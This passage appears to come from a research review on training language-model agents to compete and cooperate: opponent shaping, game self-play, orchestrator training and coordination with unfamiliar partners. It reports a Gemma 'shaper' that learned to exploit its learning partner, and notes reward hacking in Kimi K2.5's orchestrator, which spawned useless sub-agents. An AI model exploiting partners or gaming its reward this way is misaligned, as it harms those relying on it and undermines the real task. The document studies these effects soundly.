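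Freezing the Advantage Alignment agent protected it from another kind of exploitation, in which an opponent influences what its partner learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) studied this with two copies of Gemma 2 2B. One copy, an ordinary learner, updated its weights after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after every five games and was rewarded for its total score across them, so it could learn how its moves in one game changed its partner's behaviour in the next.

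In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other. The shaper scored 3.96 points a round, and its partner scored 0.10.

No extorter could get this much from a partner that chose its best reply, because such a partner could earn at least 1 point a round by always defecting. The shaper cooperated often at first, then less, then held steady for a while before it almost stopped cooperating. Perhaps by then its partner defected too rarely to discover that defecting earned more points.

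When the researchers doubled the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 3 to 6, the same method taught the shaper to cooperate and to get its partner to cooperate, and the partner earned 2.86. So a language model can learn to influence another learner, but whether the other learner benefits depends on what the shaper is rewarded for.

These experiments paired a shaper with an ordinary learner, while Weis and colleagues' explanation depends on what happens when two agents try to shape each other. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, come closer to testing that case, using small networks. They trained a rule for updating an agent's policy, partly by having the agent play its own copy. The resulting agents came first in a tournament of five games and did best of all the entrants when each entrant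 played its own copy. However, in training games against a copy, both agents were credited with the pair's average score. That rewards cooperation directly, so the result doesn't show that two selfish shapers would learn to cooperate by themselves.

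## From board and card games to teams of agents

Most experiments so far tested models on the game they had trained on or a very similar one. Training seldom helped when the new game was less similar, as in Hua and colleagues' negotiation games. Yet two groups report that self-play at very simple games improves a model's work in teams of agents and its mathematics, which involves no other player.

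### Three games and eight exams

SPIRAL (Liu et al.) used tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade goods such as wheat and wood that each values differently. The winner scores 1, the loser −1, and a draw gives both 0, so even the trading game is zero-sum.

The baseline b is the separate running average for each game and role described earlier. After a game with result R, the baseline and the advantage A become

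b ← 0.95b + 0.05R

A = R − b

Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe has averaged 0.4 and the second −0.4. If the first player wins, its baseline rises to 0.43 and the win gets an advantage of 0.57. If the second player wins, its baseline rises to −0.33 and the win gets an advantage of 1.33, more than twice as much. Without separate baselines for the two players, the model gradually stopped reasoning before its moves, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

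With them, scores on other tasks rose. The table gives average scores on eight tests, six in mathematics and two covering science and general knowledge. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned each model on 25,000 games won by Qwen3-32B, a larger model.

| Model | Before | Imitating the larger model | Self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
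| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The result for the smallest model held up over three training runs, and doubling the number of games to imitate didn't close the gap.

The large gains are all in base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in following instructions. The last two models in the table, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Liu and colleagues report a gain of about 2 points for another such model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but the eight scores they list give an average gain of only 1.0 points.

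Some of what the base models learned was very basic. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5%. Its first training games lasted 1.7 moves on average, too short to finish a game of tic-tac-toe, so many of them probably ended with an invalid move. By the end of training, its games lasted 9.6 moves on average.

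Ordinary instruction tuning seems to teach much of this too. The self-play model won 59.5% of the time against Gemini over six games, three of them new to it, while an instruction-tuned model with no game training won 57.6%. In Simple Negotiation, the instruction-tuned model was clearly ahead, winning 46.2% of the time compared with 33.2% for the self-play model.

Self-play did help more than imitation on larger versions of the same games, such as tic-tac-toe on a 5×5 board and poker with five cards. The self-play model won 36.1% of these games on average and the imitator 18.4%. The gap was much smaller on the original versions (47.1% against 39.1%). *Stratagem*, a later system in the same line, got its best results on six of nine tests when it was trained on several games instead of one, which also suggests that variety helps.

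### Adding a cooperative game

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, which could already reason step by step, by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Mini Hanabi. Hanabi players see each other's cards but not their own, and use a limited number of hints to help each other play cards in the right order. The mini version has two colours, two ranks and a maximum score of 4.

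The researchers reserved a harder counterpart of each training game for testing: Connect Four, Leduc Hold'em (poker with six cards and two rounds of betting) and Simple Hanabi (with three colours).

Their version of GRPO gives each turn its own credit. For turn k of a game with K turns, the advantage is

Aₖ = (rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + r_K) − m

where r is the reward for a turn and m is the average of such sums for the same game and role. Suppose a Hanabi player's three turns earn 1, 0 and 1 points. The sums from each turn onwards are 2, 1 and 1. If m is 1.2, the advantages are 0.8, −0.2 and −0.2. The last turn comes out below average although it earned a point, because little of the game was left, so this is still a rough measure of a move's worth.

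Removing the separate averages for each role made little difference to a model trained only on Hanabi, where both players share the score.

The model trained on all three games scored 54.6 in Leduc Hold'em and 36.8 in Simple Hanabi, on a scale from the worst result observed (0) to the best possible (100). Yuan and colleagues report gains of 28.7% and 22.9%, respectively. The Hanabi scores come from games with a copy of the model, so they don't measure how well it would play with other partners.

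Much of the improvement in Mini Hanabi had little to do with learning to cooperate. Training on Mini Hanabi itself raised the score from 30.0 to 55.6. Training only on tic-tac-toe, which has no hidden information and no partner to help, raised it to 50.5, about 80% of the gain from training on Mini Hanabi.

The tic-tac-toe model's habit of finishing its replies in time carried over to Mini Hanabi. The researchers gave a bonus of up to 0.5 per turn for short replies. When they removed it, the model's Mini Hanabi score fell from 50.5 to 38.2, and the share of games it lost through overlong replies rose from 9.6% to 20.4%.

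### Joining a debate

Yuan and colleagues then put the trained models into two existing multi-agent systems, without further training, and gave them mathematics and science questions. In MAD, short for multi-agent debate, two debaters argue for different answers before a judge. In AutoGen, agents work on the answer together. These are average scores on seven tests:

| Extra training | Working alone | Debate | AutoGen |
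| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (Qwen3-4B) | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| SPIRAL | 63.8 | 73.4 | 80.1 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 63.5 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Kuhn poker | 61.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Mini Hanabi | 62.1 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| All three games | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

The model trained on all three games gained 3.5 points in debate and 3.0 in AutoGen. Its largest gain on a single test was 10.0 points in AutoGen on AIME, a mathematics competition, but AIME has only 30 problems, so the model went from 17 correct answers to 20. Its 7.6-point gain in debate on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, is more substantial, at 15 more correct answers. An 8-billion-parameter model trained in the same way gained an average of 2.6 points in debate and 3.9 in AutoGen.

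Little of this seems to come from better individual reasoning. The model also gained 2.1 points when working alone, but nearly all of that came from one test, AQUA. The untrained model scored 39.8% on AQUA alone and 80.7% in debate, a gap wide enough to suggest that the marking software missed many correct solo answers. On the other six tests, the average gain was 0.4 points alone, 3.6 in debate and 3.3 in AutoGen.

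I think this is the best evidence in either study that self-play taught something specific to working with other agents. The comparison isn't clean, because the researchers tested solo and team work with different software.

What the model learned could be theory of mind or something more ordinary. Yuan and colleagues sorted the model's failures in debate on GPQA-Diamond. Problems such as formatting errors and repetition fell by about 7%, while failures between agents fell by 11.5%, mainly because the model strayed from the task and ignored the other agent less often. They also quote a trained model's output, which points out that a collaborator hadn't used the word that ends the conversation and suggests that the collaborator may be unsure of its answer. That is an inference about another agent's state of mind, but it is one selected example, and they don't count how often the untrained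 model makes such inferences.

### Competitive or cooperative games?

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models need cooperative games to learn skills for cooperative work. Their main evidence comes from a version of their model trained only on tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker. It scored 75.2 in debate, almost as high as the full version's 76.0, and 80.3 in AutoGen, where the full version scored 82.2.

Two AIME problems and one from AMC, another mathematics competition, account for over 70% of the AutoGen difference. The full version probably also played 50% more games, because each type of game in the mix added 128 examples to every training step.

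The results for single games suggest otherwise. Kuhn poker is purely competitive, yet the model trained on it did exactly as well in AutoGen as the one trained on Hanabi. In debate, the models trained on the two competitive games did better than the Hanabi model, as the researchers would expect, but only by about a point.

In Mini Hanabi, the model trained on tic-tac-toe scored 50.5 and the one trained on poker scored 45.0, but the model trained on both scored 24.5, below the untrained model's 30.0. Competition or cooperation doesn't explain why training on both games hurt when training on either one helped. Results may vary a lot between training runs, in which case differences of a point or two between game types mean little.

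### Would any training have done?

Training on mathematics problems, without an opponent, can produce about the same gain as self-play. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 46.0 on the eight tests after Liu and colleagues trained it on mathematics with ordinary reinforcement learning, compared with 44.5 after self-play. Self-play after the mathematics training raised the average to 48.1, so the games may add something, but the researchers didn't test whether more mathematics training would have added as much.

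Not every kind of reinforcement learning works, though. Liu and colleagues trained the same model on Kuhn poker against several opponents:

| Opponent in training | Average on the eight tests |
| --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 34.0 |
| Mistral Small 3, fixed | 29.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, fixed | 33.4 |
| Itself | 43.4 |

Training against an opponent that moved at random also failed. So neither reward for playing poker nor practice with the game's format is enough.

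Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model only learned to exploit its fixed opponents, citing its win rate against Gemini, which rose from 0% to 62.5%, while its win rate in self-play stayed near 50%. But real improvement would also raise the win rate against Gemini, and a model playing a recent copy of itself will win about half its games whatever it learns. The initial 0% suggests a simpler problem. A model that loses every game earns the same reward for every attempt, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

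Yuan and colleagues' test with fixed opponents has a similar weakness. Their fixed poker opponent played the Nash equilibrium, bluffing just often enough that some of the learner's choices, like calling and folding with the queen in the earlier example, earn the same on average. The learner can learn little about those choices from such an opponent. The resulting model lost every tic-tac-toe game and scored zero in Hanabi. Random moves would sometimes have avoided defeat, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers.

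Their tic-tac-toe result is more informative. A model trained against a fixed search program became better at tic-tac-toe than the self-play model, but worse at Connect Four and both versions of Hanabi. This fits the idea that a fixed opponent teaches narrower skills. The hidden-role experiments by He and colleagues are a counterexample. In those experiments, training against a fixed language model carried over to some new games, while self-play training collapsed.

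Longer reasoning during play doesn't explain the gains. In SPIRAL, the model's output fell from 4,061 tokens per move to 2,032, and Yuan and colleagues rewarded short replies. Tidier reasoning is still a plausible explanation. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for patterns in the model's reasoning, and late in training it found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the game samples and 71% of the mathematics solutions. They call this near-perfect transfer, but similar rates in two kinds of task don't show that one caused the other. Working through cases is normal in mathematics, so a model trained only on mathematics might do it just as often.

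The controls therefore rule out longer replies as the explanation for the gains, as well as the idea that any reward in any game would produce them. But the model may have improved by learning better reasoning habits, which it could learn without other agents. Yuan and colleagues could test this by giving Qwen3-4B the same amount of training on mathematics alone and then testing it in the debate and AutoGen. If it gained as much there, training with other players would not have been necessary.

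### One director, many assistants

Commercial developers also train models to work in teams, but usually say little about how. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey from May 2026, found only one public industrial case in its collection where the developer explicitly disclosed using reinforcement learning to train the agent in charge. The developer was the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the model was Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters.

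Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an "agent swarm". One agent, the orchestrator, creates sub-agents, such as a researcher or a fact checker, and gives each a separate job. The sub-agents work at the same time and report to the orchestrator, which writes the answer. The system can use up to 100 sub-agents.

Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The sub-agents were frozen earlier versions of the model, and the training algorithm treated their reports as information from the environment, like search results. The researchers chose this design because of the credit assignment problem. A team can reach the right answer even if one sub-agent does poor work, or the wrong answer even if most do well. Training every agent on the final result would therefore reward some poor work and punish some good work.

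The orchestrator's reward is

r = λ₁ × r(parallel) + λ₂ × r(finish) + r(performance)

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because otherwise it tended to do everything itself. This can lead to reward hacking, where the orchestrator creates dozens of sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the middle term rewards it for the share of assigned jobs that its sub-agents finish. The last term measures the quality of the final answer. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end the reward depended only on the final answer.

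Training also limited how long the team could take. At each stage, Moonshot counts the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent:

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + longest sub-agent's steps)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to launch three sub-agents that need 4, 6 and 10 steps. The stage counts as 11 steps, although the team takes 21 in total. Splitting the longest job evenly between two sub-agents reduces the count to 7. Adding a sub-agent to help with one of the shorter jobs instead leaves the count at 11.

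The swarm did better than a single K2.5 agent on three tests of searching and handling large amounts of material:

| Test | Single agent | Swarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

It was also 3 to 4.5 times faster on WideSearch. But a single agent that discarded its old history when a long search filled its memory scored 74.9 on BrowseComp, so a single agent could achieve most of the gain on that benchmark. Moonshot also doesn't report results for an untrained orchestrator with the same sub-agents, which would show how much the training contributed.

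The orchestrator learns to divide labour, which means judging which parts of a task are independent and perhaps what its sub-agents can manage. The sub-agents don't bargain with it or adjust to one another, and they have no aims of their own for it to work out. They are fixed partners, so the orchestrator faces a single-agent learning problem. The same hierarchy appears outside Moonshot's work. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a system in which one orchestrator plans the work, creates the sub-agents and combines their results.

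Training an orchestrator may not require a team of agents. *Orchestra-o1* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator without running any sub-agents, which took much less compute. Instead, a judge scored each of the orchestrator's decisions, using an expert's decision and the correct answer for reference.

### Training the assistants

Developers can also freeze the main agent and train its assistant. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes a search agent that finds documents for a frozen model. Its reward is

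accuracy with its documents − accuracy with ordinary search

If the frozen model answers 50% of questions correctly with ordinary search and 65% with the assistant's documents, the assistant receives a reward of 0.15. This method comes closer than Moonshot's to teaching negotiation, theory of mind and coordination, because the assistant has to learn which documents help its partner. But it trains with only one unchanging partner, and what helps that model may not help another.

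*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) describes a way to train a main agent and its sub-agents together for research tasks. The agents share one set of weights, as in self-play, and their prompts assign their roles. During training, a judge assesses how useful each sub-agent's report was, so a good report can earn credit even if the final answer is wrong. The researchers argue that freezing the sub-agents prevents the two roles from adapting to each other. Freezing them can also leave the main agent with unfamiliar partners after training, if its sub-agents then run on the updated model instead of the old one.

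Joint training is the only one of these methods in which both sides learn from each other. It also brings back the main risk of self-play, which is that the main agent and its sub-agents could settle on a way of giving instructions and writing reports that works well between copies of one model but poorly with any other model.

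## Coordinating with unfamiliar agents

Agents from different companies may have to work together without practice, for example when coding assistants based on different models edit the same program. Two studies from November 2026, by overlapping groups at Oxford, seem to reach opposite conclusions about how well language models do this without training on the task.

### A cat, a dog and a light bulb

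Hayler and colleagues tested models on a game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. Bob, on the other side of a wall, has to guess which it is. Alice has three kinds of move:

- She can turn on a light on Bob's side, or leave it off, for free.
- She can remove the wall, which costs 5 points and shows Bob the animal.
- She can end the game for 1 point.

If the game continues, Bob can guess or give up. A correct guess earns 10 points, a wrong guess loses 10, and giving up earns half a point. The players share one score.

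Removing the wall earns a certain −5 + 10 = 5 points. Using the light could earn 10, but only if both players think it means the same animal. If they agree with probability p, the average score is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

which is more than 5 only if p is above 0.75. The rules give no reason for "on" to mean cat rather than dog. Between strangers who each pick a meaning at random, p is 0.5 and the light earns nothing on average. Even a popular convention may not be popular enough. By the same calculation as for the drivers, more than about 85% of agents would have to read "on" the same way before the light is worth using.

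### Two natural conventions

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini noted in its written reasoning that neither meaning was inherently better and that removing the wall was very safe. But it then decided that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat, and used the light. GPT-5.2 reasoned that the natural convention was "light on = dog" and didn't consider giving up.

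Hayler and colleagues also put each model in the same position 100 times. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light no matter which animal they saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, made the best choices. As Alice they removed the wall, and as Bob they gave up if they saw only a light. But they removed the wall less often when the researchers replaced "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light, so their understanding of the problem wasn't very reliable either.

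More reasoning sometimes lowered scores. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.2 points with little reasoning and 0.9 with a lot, because it more often assumed that a shared convention existed. Some newer models improved with more reasoning. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at the lowest setting but did so 74% of the time at the highest. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 11%, although the older GPT-5.2 removed it in about three-quarters of cases.

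The researchers also had models write a program for both roles in a single answer, and then paired programs from different answers. These are the average scores:

| Model that wrote the program | With itself | With the same model's other programs | With other models' programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
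| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |

The third column is based on only three pairs per model. Still, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were each consistent across their own answers but lost points on average when paired with programs from other models.

Many of the programs matched the first animal with the first signal but disagreed about which signal came first. Some put "on" first, while others put "off" first, treating off as 0 and on as 1. Alphabetical order for the animals also differs between languages, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

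Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy didn't help. When told this, GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. It wrongly acted as if it had a consistent idea of the natural convention.

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast also played nine coordination tasks with copies of themselves, choosing one move at a time. Hayler and colleagues found high failure rates in seven of the nine, counting any rate clearly above zero as high. These rates ranged from 4% to 53%. The highest was in Cat and Dog, where Grok earned nothing or lost points in more than half its games.

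These failures don't show exactly what the models lack. A model may fail to notice that no convention exists, as GPT-5.2's reasoning suggests, or it may notice and still misjudge how its partner will read the signal, as Gemini's reasoning suggests.

### Agreeing on advice instead of signals

Developers can't agree in advance on a convention for every task, but they could agree on some general advice. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short set of principles and added it to each agent's prompt. Under these principles, an agent should avoid any action that depends on a convention with an equally good alternative, or on a division of roles that the players could just as well reverse.

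Models given this advice removed the wall in Cat and Dog. Four models from different developers scored exactly 5 in every pairing, although each pair played only five games. When copies of the same model played together, the advice reduced failures in six of the nine tasks for Grok and in five for GPT-5.2.

The advice also made the agents too cautious. In a ten-round game similar to Cat and Dog, players can try out a signal and keep it if it works. Grok averaged 96 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 83 without the advice, but with it both took the safe option in every round and scored 50. In another task, two players have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. The advice raised Grok's failure rate from 14% to 30%, because each player waited for the other to go first.

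Avoiding conventions is also a mistake when the agents share one. In a small card game with two equally good conventions, programs written by different models averaged 9.5 points out of 10 because they all matched letters with numbers in the obvious order, A with 1 and C with 2. Older methods that ignore names play it safe and score 8. Advice to avoid conventions lowered the programs' average to 7.1. Models that learned from similar text can therefore share conventions that nobody taught them for the task, but they need to judge when a convention is obvious enough to rely on.

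GPT-5.4 then revised the advice over many trials. The final advice was about two-thirds shorter and included an instruction to prefer actions that would still make sense if the partner interpreted the situation differently. Grok coordinated better using this advice than using the handwritten version. Neither raised the models' scores in a small version of Hanabi, where many mistakes happened because players made different assumptions about what a hint meant.

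### Training for strangers

Before language models, researchers tried to solve this problem by changing how agents train. Other-play, the method introduced with the ten-lever game, trains an agent with a copy of itself but randomly swaps equivalent labels for one of them. In Cat and Dog, this would reverse the meaning of the light in half the games. Signalling would then earn nothing on average, so the agent would learn to remove the wall instead. The method works only if its designers know which labels they can swap without changing the game.

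Population training instead prepares an agent for many conventions. In fictitious co-play, researchers train several agents by self-play and save early and late versions of each, so the set includes partners of different skill. They then train a new agent to work with all of them. This takes a lot of computing power, and the set may still leave out the kind of partner the agent meets later. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) say that training with varied partners often fails to prepare agents for new ones. Their method blocks some situations in a task to create many virtual versions of it, which exposes the agent to a wider range of imperfect partners.

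### Programs that revise themselves

Chirra and colleagues used coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing, running and editing programs. They did not train the models, but gave each agent up to two hours to write a program that plays a cooperative game. The agent received the rules but no strategy, and it couldn't see the game's source code or use the internet.

The agent knew that its program would play with programs written independently, but it could test the program only by having it play itself. It recorded the reason for each change and chose which version to submit. The finished program played without further help from the language model. Each model did this six times, with separate workspaces and differently worded instructions.

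One of the games was Overcooked V2, a harder version of the cooking game. Players gain 20 points for a correct dish and lose 20 for a wrong one. The game's six standard kitchens test three kinds of coordination. In the "demonstration" kitchens, only one cook can see the order, and the other has to infer it from the ingredients its partner uses. In the "grounded" kitchens, a cook can give up 5 points to press a button that displays the order. In the "test-time" kitchens, the cooks have to work out a signal as they play, using the results of their deliveries.

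The table gives cross-play scores between separate runs of the same method or model:

| Kitchen | Conventional self-play | Best older method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration, simple | 36 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demonstration, wide | 40 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded, simple | −55 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | −12 | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | −81 | 7 | 155 | 172 |
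| Test-time, wide | −30 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

In the first kitchen, agents trained by conventional self-play scored 172 with themselves and 36 with agents from other runs. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 200 and 196, respectively. In the simple grounded kitchen, however, the conventional agents scored 154 with themselves, while Fable's programs scored 134. Perhaps the trained agents had learned private signals that let them avoid the penalty for pressing the button.

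Programs written by different models also worked together, scoring higher than separate runs of the same older method did when paired. The best results came from pairing Astra's programs with Fable's. Some programs still did worse with other programs than with copies of themselves. In the wide test-time kitchen, Claude Opus 5's programs scored 209 when each was paired with itself but 120 when they were paired with one another.

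The programs also did well at Yokai, a game in which two players look at face-down cards and move them into groups by colour. With nine cards and perfect memory, the best cross-play score among older agents was 4.8, from other-play. Astra's programs reached 7.3 and Fable's 7.0. With sixteen cards, older agents scored zero even when paired with themselves, while both models' programs scored 8.0 in cross-play.

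Because the policies are programs, anyone can read how they handle a partner. In one of Fable's programs for the test-time kitchens, the cook considers 17 possible meanings of its partner's position and direction, including that they mean nothing. It updates the probability of each as dishes succeed or fail. In one of Astra's programs, a cook that can see the order places a marker and watches which ingredient the other cook adds. If the signal works, the first cook uses it again, and if the other cook does nothing, the first cook tries a different signal.

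This looks like functional theory of mind, but the researchers chose these examples to illustrate what the programs could do. Running the same programs without this code would show how much the code contributes to their scores.

### Learning Hanabi from a written guide

Older methods still do better in Hanabi when agents play with others trained in the same way. Their agents score above 24 out of 25 in the two-player game, while the coding agents' programs score about 19 or 20. Chirra and colleagues suggest this is because it's hard to write a program that updates its beliefs correctly over a long history of hints, while a neural network can learn to do this from billions of moves.

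Human Hanabi players often agree on conventions before a game. In one popular set, written by a community called the H-Group, players normally discard their oldest card that nobody has hinted at. A partner then knows which card is likely to be discarded next and can use a hint to save it. Some coding agents received the basic level of the H-Group's guide.

They tested the programs with two kinds of unfamiliar partner: neural networks trained on records of human games, and the Will-Hanabi bot, which enthusiasts wrote to follow the H-Group's conventions. The bot scores 21.1 when it plays with itself.

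| Agent | With its own kind | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, rules only | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with the guide | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid using GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

(Off-belief learning starts by training an agent to read its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, which discourages secret signals.)

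Separate runs of the method in the first row coordinate almost perfectly with each other but score only 4.4 with a bot that follows human conventions. The runs seem to share habits that people don't have.

The guide helped greatly with the Will-Hanabi bot but made no consistent difference with the bots trained on human games. It also hurt weaker models. When GPT-5.6 Luna's programs played with one another, they scored 13.2 with only the rules and 0.9 with the guide.

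In three-player games, strong models used the guide to carry out a move called a finesse. One player hints at a card that isn't playable yet. The next player has to realise that the hint makes sense only if they hold the card that must be played first, and play it without having seen it. Astra's programs completed about a third of the available finesses with the guide and none without it.

The hybrid in the last row combines written conventions with self-play. The researchers trained a small neural network to minimise

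L = L(self-play) + 0.2 × L(imitation)

where the first term is lower when the network scores well with itself, and the second is lower when it makes the same moves as the coding agent's program. The program steers the network towards the human conventions, and self-play teaches it to play well within them. This gave the best results with both kinds of bot in the two-player game. With four or five players, the hybrid did no better with the Will-Hanabi bot than Astra's program alone.

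### Why the two studies disagree

Hayler and colleagues mostly tested models from an earlier generation, and their programs came from a single answer. To find out how much each of these matters, Chirra and colleagues tried three ways of generating a program with the same model. Here are the cross-play scores in the simple demonstration kitchen:

| Model | One answer | First version with coding tools | After testing and revision |
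| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56 | 9 | 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88 | 105 | 174 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 151 | 148 | 191 |

Performance depended on both the model and whether it tested and revised its work. Astra's single answers beat the best older methods in nine of ten games and kitchens. Across three models, testing and revision improved on the first version in all 30 comparisons and on the single answer in 25 of the 30. Coding tools alone usually didn't help.

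But newer models don't fully explain the difference in results, because both studies tested GPT-5.6 Sol. When it chose moves directly in Cat and Dog, it used the light in at least 89% of cases, but its revised programs scored between 129 and 202 in cross-play across the six kitchens.

It probably matters that Cat and Dog gives players only one chance to use a signal whose meaning is arbitrary. In the kitchens, by contrast, an ingredient in the pot shows what to cook, a button displays the order, or the players can see whether a signal worked and try again.

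The two studies also gave models different instructions. Hayler and colleagues told models to aim for a high score with independent partners. Chirra and colleagues did the same, but also told the coding agents to avoid "a private convention" that works only when both players use the same program. That warning is close to the shared advice that had fixed the problem in Cat and Dog. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked for the highest self-play score, stronger models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. So more capable models were also better at finding specialised conventions when those helped meet the goal. Running the newest coding agents on Cat and Dog, with and without the warning about private conventions, would help separate these explanations.

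The models may also have seen material about the games in their training text. Both Claude models that the researchers questioned could name all six standard kitchens, but Astra couldn't name any. In two new kitchens, Astra's programs scored 66 and 77 in cross-play, compared with 31 and 36 for conventional self-play. Memory of published solutions therefore can't account for all the results.

The coding agents used games between copies only to test and edit a program, and the language models' weights didn't change. Only the Hanabi hybrid involved training by self-play, and that changed a separate small network. The coding agents' coordination therefore came from what the models could already do, combined with clear instructions and a chance to test their work, rather than from multi-agent training on these tasks. Anyone claiming that multi-agent training teaches coordination now has to show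 that it works better than this approach.

### When copies need different roles

Being identical helps agents when they need to make the same choice and hinders them when they need to make different ones. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 13 models in one-round games without communication. Each model knew that the other player was a copy of itself.

Suppose two copies earn a point each if they choose different options. If each picks option A with probability p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. Truly identical, independent players can therefore do no better than choosing at random. The researchers score this level as 0, the best possible joint result as 1 and the worst as −1. Copies that differ three-quarters of the time score 0.5, and copies that always choose the same option score −1.

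Most of the small open models did well in games that reward matching but badly in games that reward differing. Three models from Google's Gemma family scored below −0.5 in games that reward differing. With two options, that would mean that the copies chose differently less than a quarter of the time, compared with half the time if they had chosen at random instead of reasoning.

GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the same kind of game, which identical players couldn't do without something to tell them apart. Sinishaw and colleagues say that the copies had no player number to break the tie, but their description of the method says that the copies acted as Player 1 and Player 2. A model could use those labels by, for example, having Player 1 take the first option. If that is what happened, the better models coordinated by using a difference already in the prompt, not by reasoning about each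 other.

Coordination was harder in teams. With four to six agents and three options, most models did worse than the equilibrium in nearly every type of game. Cost kept the researchers from testing the two strongest models in teams.

### Finding out what a partner can do

A cautious agent avoids bad conventions but may never find a good one. An agent that always adapts to its partner may also miss better conventions. If two people start talking in English but both speak French better, they will stay in English unless one of them tries French.

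*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) trains small neural networks, not language models, to take this step. It first trains partners that each follow one convention, then adaptive partners that can follow several conventions but not all. The final agent learns to play with both kinds without being told which it has met, so it has to test what its partner can do.

They compared this agent with ones trained by other population methods. One test was a 20-round matching game in which some conventions gave higher rewards than others. With adaptive partners, ConventionPlay scored 52.6 on a normalised scale, compared with 48.1 for the best alternative and 24.0 for fictitious co-play. With partners that could use only one convention, ConventionPlay scored 36.6, slightly below fictitious co-play's 37.4, because it used three to six rounds to test a partner that couldn't adapt.

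In a manufacturing game, the gap with adaptive partners was much larger, 53.7 against 14.5 for the best alternative. The other agents often got stuck because each waited for its partner to commit to a plan, much as Grok's two players had waited at the bridge.

Sriraman and colleagues report that, when conventions differ in value, agents gain 10 to 50% with adaptive partners and lose up to 5% with fixed ones. The researchers programmed some of the test partners by hand, so the agent hadn't simply memorised its training partners. This is good evidence that multi-agent training can teach an agent to explore what a partner can do. But the tasks had only a handful of conventions, which the training partners covered well, whereas a language model talking to a stranger faces far more possibilities.

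### Learning to cooperate from recorded games

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had 17 language models play Hanabi, choosing one move at a time. The best averaged around 15 points out of 25, while strong human players score above 20. The models were older than those that wrote programs in the Oxford study, and the scoring was more generous because teams kept their points after losing all their lives.

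The researchers also tested teams that mixed two models. With copies of itself, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini player and the rest o4-mini scored between those averages. Agents trained from scratch by self-play often score far worse with unfamiliar partners. The language models seem to have avoided this because they shared enough general knowledge of the game, though this was only one pair of models.

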